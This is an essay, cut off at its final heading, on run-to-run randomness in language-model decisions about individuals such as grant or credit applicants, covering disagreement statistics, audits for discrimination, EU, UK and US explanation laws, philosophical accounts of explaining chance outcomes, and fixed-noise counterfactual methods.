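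For immigration, *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested eight models on five clear-cut rules, 20 times per case, to see whether an emotional story would sway them. The story changed outcomes by 0.8 percentage points overall, and not at all for the rule that an asylum claim must arrive within 365 days. This is good evidence that models can apply a deadline. The study doesn't measure how much decisions vary when an unchanged case is rerun, and it provides little evidence about harder questions, such as whether to believe a claimant's account of persecution.

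### Measuring one person's exposure

The 100 runs of Ana's file also give a measure of her own exposure to chance. Let p be the probability of refusal on any run. Two runs disagree if the first refuses and the second approves, with probability p(1 − p), or the other way round, with the same probability. The disagreement rate is therefore:

2p(1 − p)

For Ana, p is 0.7, so the rate is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The rate is highest, at 0.5, when refusal and approval are equally likely, and falls to about 0.02 when the chance of refusal is 99 per cent.

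Because she has already been refused, her chance of a different result on a second attempt is the probability of approval, 30 per cent, not the 42 per cent disagreement rate. That rate describes how much the system's answer depends on which run counts. It assumes that nothing else changes and that the runs are independent, which rules out repeating them with one fixed seed.

A short test can easily miss instability. Suppose the deployer runs another applicant's file 20 times and gets 20 refusals. If the true chance of approval on each run is q, the probability of seeing no approvals is (1 − q)²⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest q that the test leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

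q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

After 20 identical refusals, the system could still approve the applicant on up to about 14 per cent of runs. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit. The deployer would need about 300 identical results to lower the limit to 1 per cent.

With only three runs, as in Cai and colleagues' study, Ana's results would all agree 37 per cent of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and her case would then count as consistent. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of the less likely outcome would get the same result every time in 73 per cent of three-run tests and 35 per cent of ten-run tests. The shares of mixed cases reported in the triage studies are therefore minimums. Even after 100 runs, Ana's true chance of refusal could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 79 per cent, which puts her disagreement rate between roughly 33 and 48 per cent.

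### Why averages and accuracy hide the problem

Suppose 1,000 people apply for the grant, and the average disagreement rate is 4.2 per cent. Everyone might have about a 2 per cent chance of an unusual decision, or 900 people might get the same decision every time while the other 100 are in Ana's position. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, one applicant in ten gets a decision that depends heavily on luck.

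Priest's results look more like the second case. If GPT-4o-mini's 3.8 per cent disagreement had been spread evenly over the complaints, about half of them would have had at least one decision that differed from the rest among their 36 versions, but only 14.6 per cent did. Within that group, two versions of the same complaint disagreed about 26 per cent of the time.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar spread among models that graded other models' answers. On average, about 14 per cent of their preferences flipped on repetition, but on one question the figure was 56 per cent. (Small samples can exceed the 50 per cent ceiling. Ten runs split five and five contain 25 disagreeing pairs out of 45.)

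The decisions that change tend to be the close ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Jev marked answers against grading criteria five times. On one set of chemistry answers, about 3 per cent of its verdicts changed at least once, and all of these had an average probability between 40 and 60 per cent, close to the 50 per cent dividing line.

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* reports the same pattern with a conventional credit model. Retraining the model on more data barely changed its overall performance but changed 23 of 1,937 decisions. All 23 applicants' original scores were within 1.6 percentage points of a cut-off, and their scores moved no further than other people's. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 55.8 to 54.9 per cent, just enough to change a denial to a referral.

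A deployer could therefore save money by rerunning only the close cases, but it would miss some decisions that change, such as Claude Opus 5's one odd decision, which was on a clear approval. Reruns can also help find people whose decisions depend on their wording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), dilemmas that got different verdicts from a model in identical runs were more likely to get a new verdict when the researchers changed the text. The link was weak for GPT-4.1 and moderate for DeepSeek.

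An accuracy score can't show how often decisions change, because it counts correct decisions without recording who received them. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted the same 1,131 research records twice, keeping those that seemed relevant. Of 316 relevant records, the first run kept 261 and the second kept 262, so the runs look almost equally accurate. But the first run kept 14 relevant records that the second rejected, and the second kept 15 that the first rejected, so the outcome for 29 relevant records depended on which run was used. If these had been benefit claims, 29 eligible people would have been approved in one run and denied in the other.

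Small models can often change their answers to the same question even when their overall accuracy stays nearly constant. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same exam questions ten times and called a model consistent on a question if at least nine answers matched. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3-8B was consistent on only 53 per cent of general-knowledge questions, although its accuracy typically varied by less than half a percentage point between rounds. At a temperature of 1, it was consistent on 11 per cent, and its accuracy was almost as steady. Three larger models of roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters were consistent on 87 to 99 per cent.

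Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy. GPT-5.2 got 12 of Janiszewski and colleagues' 50 triage cases wrong on all ten runs. In another test in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, a small model at a temperature of zero gave perfectly repeatable decisions on 32 real credit applications because it approved all of them. If a deployer reported only how often decisions repeat, that system would get a perfect score.

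### Telling arbitrariness from discrimination

Ana's two outcomes are *arbitrary* because they differ without any relevant cause. Decisions are *discriminatory* here if they differ by group, for example if applicants with foreign-sounding names get grants less often than others with the same facts. Auditors often look for this by changing only the name on an application and comparing the results. If the system's decisions also vary by chance, that test can falsely suggest discrimination or fail to detect it.

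Suppose an auditor runs Ana's file once under her own name and once under the name John, and the name has no effect. The system will refuse Ana and approve John 21 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.3). Seen alone, that pair of results looks like clear evidence of discrimination. The system will approve Ana and refuse John just as often, but an auditor who runs the file only once under each name can't see that.

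When Ul Haq and colleagues reran unchanged CVs through GPT-6 Luna, 30 per cent of the shortlisted candidates dropped out. Adding a name, or a line stating gender, ethnicity or origin, removed between 24.5 and 50 per cent, so ordinary variation between runs could account for much of that change. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the added details changed the shortlist less than an ordinary rerun did.

Random variation can also hide real bias. Jev's scores were so stable that Ul Haq and colleagues could detect group differences of well under one point out of 100. GPT-6 Luna's estimated group differences were about the same size, but its scores varied eight times as much from run to run, so nobody could tell whether those differences were real. In Ana's case, if one name led to refusal 70 per cent of the time and another 65 per cent, an auditor would need about 1,400 runs for each name to have an 80 per cent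 chance of detecting the gap. The best protection is to measure how much the results vary when nothing changes, and then check whether changing the name makes a difference beyond that variation.

Repeating a test doesn't help if the comparison is unfair. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and triage to five models, changing the names on otherwise identical applications. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. A side test with reworded instructions seemed to show lower ratings for Black applicants, by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the groups in that test had received different applications, and the gap shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared matched applications. Candidates also gained slightly from being listed first, an advantage at least comparable to any race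 or gender effect the study measured. An audit that always listed one group first could report that advantage as bias.

A system can also pass a discrimination audit and still make arbitrary decisions, because random changes in opposite directions cancel out in a group average. In Priest's main test, complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-class people won money more often, but by less than half a percentage point in each case. The same systems gave inconsistent decisions on 10 to 23 per cent of complaints. Priest therefore recommends that auditors report group gaps separately from how often individual decisions change.

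Reducing the gaps between groups may not make individual decisions more stable. When Priest had every complaint rewritten in a single plain style before the decision, GPT-4o-mini's education gap shrank by 94 per cent and its class gap by 87 per cent. The test detected no improvement in the stability of individual decisions, presumably because the plain version was one more wording. For Jev, the same rewriting reversed the age and education gaps, so that younger and less educated styles did slightly better.

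## What does the law say the person must be told?

In the European Union and the UK, Ana has a legal right to an explanation of her refusal, and a US lender would also have to give her one if she had applied for a loan. None of these laws expressly requires the system to give her the same answer twice. The law is unsettled on whether the deployer must tell her that 30 of 100 runs approved her, although the EU's highest court has ruled in the case of a customer who had two conflicting results.

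The duties differ in whom they bind and in how much of the decision a machine must make:

| Law | Who owes the explanation | Decisions covered | What the person gets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 (EU) | The organisation that controls the data, usually the deployer | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | On request, the logic, significance and consequences | In force |
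| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) (EU) | The lender | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | On request, an explanation of the assessment | Applies from 20 November 2026, through national laws |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The deployer | Decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems | On request, the AI's role and the decision's main elements | Start date open to argument |
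| UK GDPR, Article 22C | The organisation that controls the data | Solely automated, with significant effects | Information about the decision, without asking | In force; the regulator published draft guidance in March 2026 |
| ECOA and Regulation B (US) | The lender | Credit refusals, automated or not | Specific reasons | In force |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Organisations that use automated decision technology | Adverse decisions the technology contributed to | Disclosure, correction and reconsideration | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
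| Privacy regulations (California) | Businesses, but not public agencies | Significant decisions with little or no human judgement | On request, the logic and the outcome | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |

### The ten-euro phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must let the person give her view, contest the decision and obtain human review. If a law authorises the automation, as might happen with a public grant like Ana's, that law must provide the safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and for the significance and expected consequences of the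 automated decision for her.

Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR requires an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely ended the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment's logic to her. The firm went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had explained her score by saying that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it supplied nothing more after losing. The Vienna city council refused to enforce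 the ruling because it thought the firm had already said enough.

When CK challenged the council, the Vienna court noticed that the score the firm had sent her showed very good credit standing. Yet the profiling behind the decision to refuse her had apparently treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An expert advised that the firm should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the firm's information.

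In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach a specific result. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but it isn't binding. A system's complexity doesn't remove the duty to explain. A complex formula on its own doesn't satisfy that duty, nor does a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.

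The Court reached this result partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch and to "relevant" in Romanian, and the Court treated these senses as complementary. It also considered the purpose of an explanation, reasoning that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it, so an explanation that doesn't help them do so is inadequate.

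Under the judgment, a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far a change in the person's data "would have led to a different result", but the Court didn't require one. A firm that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person sees. National law can't set a general rule denying access in such cases.

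In an earlier case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency that produces the score must then provide the explanation. The same reasoning might cover an official who almost always follows a language model's recommendation, but that would extend a ruling about credit scores to a different kind of system.

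### Newer EU duties

Two newer EU laws apply even when a decision isn't solely automated. Under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, a consumer can ask for a clear explanation of a credit assessment, including its logic and risks, and for a review of the decision. She can do this whenever the assessment involves automated processing of her personal data, so a lender can't avoid the requirement by having an employee approve the result. According to the blog essay *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), these provisions apply from 20 November 2026.

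Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that the deployer must provide the explanation, and that the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

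*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive governs it. This reading is reasonable, but Article 86 gives way only "to the extent" that another law provides the right, so a consumer could argue that she keeps any part of the Article 86 right that the directive leaves out. By the same logic, Article 86 probably matters most where a person makes the final decision using an AI system's output, since the GDPR may not apply there.

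It is also debatable whether Article 86 applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, which are in three sections of the Act's Chapter III, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus neither amended nor postponed it. Under *Article 113*, provisions without their own start date apply from 2 August 2026. On that reading, people can already use the right.

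A deployer could argue that Article 86 doesn't apply yet, because it covers only "high-risk" systems and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, says the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III start in December 2027, but doesn't mention Article 86 separately. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, it is more cautious for a deployer to answer requests now.

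Older systems have a further exemption. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Deployers of language models often switch to a new model, and the Omnibus doesn't settle whether that counts as a significant change of design. The answer could decide whether thousands of people have the right.

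The delay also creates a problem for deployers that buy their systems. Article 13 requires providers to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output, and *Explanation Cards* suggests that deployers could base their explanations on that information. But Article 13 is among the postponed rules, so if Article 86 already applies, deployers must explain decisions more than a year before providers have to give them this information.

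### The UK's decision-specific reasons

Article 22C of the UK GDPR, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced, applies to significant decisions made solely by automated means. It requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human review and contest the result.

The statute doesn't define "information about decisions", but the ICO sets out what it expects in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026. Organisations must provide the information for every such decision, without waiting for a request. They must explain how they reached this decision about this person and "what its actual impact is". Repeating the privacy notice isn't enough, because it describes how the system works in general and what its consequences might be. The ICO also expects organisations to state which factors contributed and whether data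 from another organisation influenced the outcome. Ana's letter would therefore have to discuss her own circumstances and what the refusal means for her.

In ICO guidance, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks what the regulator expects. The organisation must understand the rules or factors behind its decisions well enough to explain them. It should be able to verify the results and should use a system with an audit trail that shows the key decision points. If the system evaluated alternatives, the organisation should understand why the system did not select them. This guidance is a draft interpretation of the statute, so a court could read Article 22C more narrowly.

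Article 22C doesn't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in making the decision. An official decides each asylum claim in Britain, so claimants whose cases a machine summarises probably can't rely on the article.

### US reasons for refusing credit

The longest-standing US duty to explain comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The duty predates language models by decades and applies whatever technology the lender uses.

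Regulation B's official commentary requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored", wording close to the EU court's "actually applied". But it doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how much longer she needed to have lived at her address.

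The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published circulars in 2022 and 2023 warning lenders that they had to give accurate and specific reasons even when they used complex algorithms. It withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, note that the duty remains because it comes from the statute and the regulation. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's published view of how the duty applies to AI, which may make a vague notice harder to challenge.

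Colorado's SB 26-189 extends beyond credit and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The details will depend on rules that the state's Department of Law published as an interim draft on 6 October 2026. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, graduate student Kerry Thornhill summarises the comment she filed on the draft. Her example is a rejected job applicant who is told only that the employer considered "employment information". If the reason was that the system recorded four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, the applicant needs those numbers to check the record or dispute how the employer counted. Thornhill also wants the notice to separate the factors behind the system's output from the employer's reasons for acting on it. The Act and the draft rules may not require what she proposes.

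California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions, including lending and hiring, must comply by 1 January 2027. A consumer can then ask how the technology processed her information to produce an output about her, and what the outcome was. The rules don't bind public agencies, so they would help Ana with a lender but not with a state grant.

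### What these duties mean when the model varies

No duty in the table expressly requires repeatability, although bank supervisors have their own expectations about reproducing a model's results. The best argument that EU law requires something similar is based on Article 15 of the AI Act, which will oblige providers of high-risk systems to make them accurate and robust, and to ensure they perform consistently in both respects. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) connects Article 15 to predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models make different predictions about the same person.

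Regulators could easily extend the reasoning about two models that disagree to two runs of one model that disagree, but they may not. Accuracy normally means a rate over many cases, so a provider could report a steady score even if Ana's result depended on chance. Either way, Article 15 is among the rules postponed to December 2027.

The GDPR requires the deployer to explain what it "actually applied". In Ana's case, that included the model, the instructions, the grant's rules, her file and a random draw. The Court of Justice of the European Union described a right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and its result. The deployer therefore shouldn't run her file through the model again and send her the reasons from the new run, which had no part in her refusal. The judgment concerned a scoring firm, not a language model, but this conclusion follows closely from its wording.

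The law is less clear on whether the letter must mention the random draw. Ana could argue that the draw was part of the procedure, and that she can't understand the result without knowing that the same file often succeeds. The deployer could answer that the Court didn't want every step described, and that the guidelines the Court cited call for the rationale or the criteria. Ana has the better argument, at least when chance matters as much as it did for her. Knowing that her file had a 30 per cent chance of approval could well affect whether she contests the refusal, and one sentence would be enough to tell her. The deployer's argument would be much stronger if only one run in a thousand would have approved her.

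The closest the judgment comes to this problem is its treatment of CK's two conflicting scores. The Court held that if the Vienna court found a difference between the favourable result the firm had sent her and the result of the "actual" profiling, the firm had to explain it. A deployer that has both a refusal and an approval for Ana's unchanged file is in a similar position. The comparison has limits, because the firm attributed CK's favourable score to a particular way of weighting her data, whereas Ana's two results come from one procedure and may differ only by chance.

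The Court also pointed out that CK could use her right of access to obtain the credit profile itself, since the GDPR's information duties cover personal data that an organisation generates. Ana might use the same right to ask for the results of the 100 test runs. If that reading is correct, it unfortunately gives deployers an incentive to run each case only once, because repeated tests on real files create evidence they may have to disclose. Regulators could remove that incentive by requiring deployers to measure variation, but none of these duties expressly requires it.

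Variation also undermines the counterfactual explanation that the Court suggested, because the system approved Ana on 30 runs with nothing in her file changed.

The ICO's draft applies more directly to chance, because the ICO expects organisations to understand why their system did not prefer any alternatives it considered. If the model answered in a single word, the explanation for Ana is that a random number fell below 0.70. That explains how the word was chosen but gives no reason for choosing it, and the ICO doesn't address whether such an explanation would be enough.

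Regulation B gives a US lender more room to leave out the role of chance. A random draw isn't a fact about the applicant, so the lender can probably list only the debts and short work history that its model considered. That list could be accurate even if the same factors led to approval on other runs. The applicant's lawyer might reply that factors equally consistent with approval can't be the real reasons for refusal, but that would be a new way to apply Regulation B.

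Some laws are much more specific about what the person must be told. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services that remove a post or suspend an account to state the facts they relied on, the legal or contractual ground, whether they used automated means, and how to seek redress. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls this statement of reasons the most developed existing record of its kind for individual decisions, but the statement doesn't have to include how likely the system was to decide differently.

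### Explanations that comply without helping

Górski argues that technical explanations often produce a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies with the law on paper but the customer learns nothing useful. Developers designed most explanation methods for their own work, such as finding faults in a model. In research he cites, lawyers saw documents with highlights on the passages that had most influenced a model, and weren't sure how to interpret the highlights. Some courts have also accepted very general explanations. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the weights its system gave each factor across all cases. But an application can fail because of credit history even if income carries half the weight overall. Rulings like this are difficult to reconcile with the later judgment in CK's case, which entitles people to an explanation of their own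 result.

Even an explanation of the individual result may not help someone contest it. Freiesleben and colleagues show that several popular methods are of limited use for this, including counterfactual explanations and LIME, which approximates a complex model with a simpler one. These methods describe how the model reached its output, but they don't show the applicant whether it was wrong.

One reply is that the law already forbids useless explanations, and that the organisations that send them are at fault. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal scholars expect from explanations under the GDPR, treats comprehensibility as a legal condition for a valid explanation and as something people need to use their other rights. The judgment in CK's case supports this, since it ties the explanation to her ability to contest the decision. A company that sends her a row of weights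 therefore hasn't met even the law's formal requirements.

That answers the criticism of the law better than the criticism of what happens in practice. CK, who was refused a phone contract worth €10 a month, won a final ruling in 2019. More than five years later, the Court of Justice clarified what she could ask for and returned the case to Vienna. Few people would pursue a case that long over such a small contract, so a company that sends vague letters runs little risk.

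Górski proposes adding a legal justification to the technical explanation. The letter would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and reason from them to the decision. He compares this to a court judgment, which nobody expects to describe the judge's neurons. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the Act's requirements into properties that researchers can assess, including how robust an explanation is and whether it is faithful to the model.

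A justification would probably help Ana more than a list of weights, because she could point out the error if it misquoted the rules or relied on the wrong rent. But language models easily write fluent justifications, and the system could have produced one for each of her 70 refusals and 30 approvals. If the grant's rules clearly exclude her, a sound justification shows that the refusal was correct, whatever happened on other runs. If the rules leave room for judgement, a justification can show that the refusal was permissible without explaining why the deployer refused her when the same system would often have approved the same file.

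## Can a decision that could have gone the other way be explained?

A deployer can explain why its system refused Ana by saying what made a refusal likely. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could explain why the system refused her instead of approving her, which is probably what she wants to know. Computer scientists have a related dispute about what the system would have decided if her file had been different. Whether the element of chance wrongs her depends more on what the grant is for and what the deployer tells her than on either dispute.

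### Why a refusal and not an approval?

The system refused Ben, another hypothetical applicant, as well as Ana. But it refuses his file in only 30 of 100 test runs, so his refusal was the less likely result.

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that explaining an event means deriving it from laws and particular facts. When the laws give only probabilities, he required the event to have been probable. In *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, Elliott Sober gives Hempel's threshold as a probability above 0.5. By that standard the deployer could explain Ana's refusal but not Ben's, although the same system produced both in the same way.

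Other philosophers, Wesley Salmon and Richard Jeffrey, rejected the threshold. Sober, who agrees with them, gives an example from genetics. If two parents each carry one A and one B version of a gene, each of their children has a 25 per cent chance of inheriting two As. When a child does, the parents' genes and the way they combine explain the result, even though it was unlikely.

Peter Railton proposed an account without a threshold, and in *Causal Explanation* David Lewis prefers it to Hempel's. On Railton's account, an explanation derives the chance of the event, however high or low, and then adds that the event happened. Ana's letter could read, "Given your file and our instructions, the system had a 70 per cent chance of refusing you, and it did." Ben's would read the same, but with 30 per cent. These letters would be unusually honest, but if the system had approved Ana, her letter could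 have cited the same file, instructions and odds.

Lewis also objects that, on Hempel's account, an explanation can be correct because the explainer is ignorant, and would be incorrect if the explainer knew more. Lewis thinks ignorance can only make an explanation seem correct. On Hempel's account, a deployer that had never rerun Ana's file could correctly give an explanation that a better-informed deployer couldn't.

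In Lewis's account, explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. Someone who asks why one thing happened rather than another wants to know what part of that history would have been missing if the other thing had happened. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University invited him. His liking for cool weather and trains also helped bring him to Melbourne, but it would have helped just as much to bring him to Oxford, so it doesn't explain why he went to one rather than the other.

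Lewis argues that the history before a chance event is the same whichever outcome occurs, so nothing in it can explain why one outcome occurred rather than the other. He thinks this is true whatever the odds. Ana's short work history may well have helped to cause her refusal, but it would also have been in her file if the system had approved her, so, like Lewis's liking for trains, it can't explain why she was refused rather than approved. *The Explanation of Chance Events* goes further, arguing that even an explained chance event happens, in a sense, for no reason.

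Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls Lewis's kind of position "an untenable compromise". He argues that if people can explain chance events at all, they can also explain why one happened rather than another. He uses a test set out by Sober. When refusal and approval are the only possibilities, a fact is relevant to why the system chose one over the other if it changes their probabilities. Ana's short work history would pass this test if it raised her chance of refusal from 40 to 70 per cent.

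Sober replies that this isn't enough, because a fact that changes the probability of refusal also changes the probability of approval, so it would have been just as relevant to "why approved rather than refused?" if the draw had gone the other way. He also requires the causes to make the actual outcome more probable than the alternative. A coin's bias towards heads explains why it landed heads rather than tails, but a coin's fairness doesn't. Under this rule the deployer could explain why the system refused Ana rather than approving her, since 70 is more than 30, but it could not do the same for Ben.

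Sober's rule seems right for lopsided cases, but it sharply separates applicants with a 51 and a 49 per cent chance of refusal, who are in almost the same position. He also suggests measuring the strength of such an explanation by subtracting the probability of approval from the probability of refusal, which is more useful to a deployer. The result is 0.4 for Ana, 0.02 for someone with a 51 per cent chance of refusal and 0.998 for someone with a 99.9 per cent chance. A letter that doesn't mention chance would be only slightly incomplete at 0.998 but seriously misleading at 0.02.

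Lewis had true chance in mind, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. The draw in Ana's case was only pseudo-random, so the history of her refusal differs from that of an approval. The software drew 0.52 instead of 0.83. That difference answers the question Lewis thought unanswerable, but it doesn't help Ana, because the number has nothing to do with her. She needs a difference that could also count as a reason for refusing her.

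### Changing the file and keeping the luck

Another way to approach her question is to ask what the system would have decided if her file had been different but the luck had been the same. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, developed similar methods for this. Both use a procedure called the Gumbel-max trick, which separates the model's scores from the luck of the draw:

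1. The model computes a score for each possible word, as usual.
2. The software draws a separate random number, called noise, for each word and adds it to that word's score.
3. The word with the highest total wins.

The noise has to come from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a number no larger than x is exp(−exp(−x)). Each word then wins with exactly the probability given by the softmax formula. With Ana's scores of 2.00 for "refuse" and 1.15 for "approve", "refuse" wins 70 per cent of the time, because it loses only if the noise added to "approve" exceeds the noise added to "refuse" by more than 0.85.

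Suppose that attaching a payslip would have changed Ana's scores to 1.50 for "refuse" and 1.90 for "approve", making her chance of refusal 40 per cent. The table shows two runs that refused her actual file, and what each would have decided with the payslip added and the noise unchanged.

| Noise (refuse / approve) | Totals for her actual file | Totals with the payslip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 / 0.60 | 2.20 / 1.75: refused | 1.70 / 2.50: approved |
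| 0.90 / 0.30 | 2.90 / 1.45: refused | 2.40 / 2.20: refused |

Two people with identical files and identical refusals could therefore get opposite answers to the question "would a payslip have helped?" Over many runs, the payslip would have reversed 30 of every 70 of Ana's refusals, or about 43 per cent.

If the noise is held fixed, a change that only makes the model's original choice more likely cannot lead it to choose something else. This property is called counterfactual stability. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model picks word A when A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4. If a change to the input raises A's probability to 0.7, the model must pick A again with the same noise. Similarly, a change that only made refusal more likely could not have turned Ana's refusal into an approval.

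To reuse the noise, Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each word, which adds almost no overhead. Ravfogel and colleagues instead work backwards from a finished text to noise that could have produced it. They also change the model rather than the prompt, so their method would suit questions such as whether an updated system would have refused Ana.

Fixing the noise helps find small effects that chance would otherwise hide. Chatzi and colleagues had the small model Llama 3 8B invent census records for 114 people, then changed each person's sex while keeping the noise the same. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was changed, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Comparing the men's and women's original median incomes, which were equal, would have missed this.

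The method gives less clear-cut results when a model writes at length. Chatzi and colleagues changed the name of a sea captain in a story from Lyra to Maeve and kept the same random noise. The opening stayed the same, but Lyra ended up alone while Maeve was reunited with a lost love. A long chain of reasoning about Ana could diverge in the same way.

### Running the changed file again

In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) argues that fixing the noise misrepresents a system that its designers intended to be random. In his view, running the model on the file with a payslip added shows what it might have decided, and the random draws in the original run are irrelevant. This approach, which he calls the "simple semantics", needs no access to the software that draws the random numbers, so a deployer that rents its model can use it too.

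One of his objections is that the fixed-noise answer can depend on a programming detail that doesn't affect anyone's odds. Suppose the software chooses Ana's result by drawing one number between 0 and 1. One program always assigns the bottom of the range to "refuse", while another assigns it to whichever word is more probable. Both refuse her actual file if the number is below 0.70. With the payslip, the first program refuses her below 0.40, while the second approves her below 0.60. If the number was 0.30, the payslip would have got her the grant under the second program but not the first, although both refuse each version of the file equally often.

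*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), also by Beckers, makes the general point that if nothing is known about the hidden mechanism, the probability of such a counterfactual could be anything from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no decision, *TACC* (2026) notes that the answer is unique under an extra assumption, "monotonicity", which here means that a change in favour of approval never turns an approval into a refusal. The program that reorders the words violates this assumption. With three or more outcomes, for example if the system can also refer a case to an official, Gumbel noise is only one of several possible choices. In a three-outcome example that Beckers discusses, it raises the probability of one result from 60 to 65 per cent, and he finds nothing in the original outcome to justify the increase.

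Beckers also objects to treating chance as the program's actual random seed. Some programs set the seed from the time of day. "What if Ana had attached a payslip?" could then have a different answer from "What if she had attached it and applied on Wednesday instead of Tuesday?", even though nobody who asks the first question cares about the day.

His most practical objection is that fixed noise favours the result that happened. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) also reports that the method always increases the probability of the word the model originally chose. With the payslip, Ana's chance of refusal is 40 per cent on a new run but 57 per cent if the software reuses noise from a run that refused her. This bias makes good counterfactual explanations harder to find, because they need a change that reverses the result.

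The two methods would lead to different letters. If the deployer had recorded the noise, it could use the method of Chatzi and colleagues to tell Ana, "On the run that decided your case, a payslip would have changed the result." With Beckers's method it could tell her, "With a payslip, the system would approve an application like yours about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent now." Beckers's version is the better guide if she plans to reapply, because the next run will have new noise. But it can also make odd statements true, such as that she "might have been approved" if she had lost her job, even if losing it would have raised her chance of refusal to 80 per cent. Beckers shows how to exclude such cases without holding the noise fixed.

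The fixed-noise answer seems more relevant to blame. If the agency had lost Ana's payslip, she would want to know whether she would have received the grant without the mistake. But with the noise in the second row of the table, the agency could say that losing the payslip had made no difference, even though it had halved her chance of approval. It would be fairer to tell her about the lost chance as well.

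### Does the element of chance wrong her?

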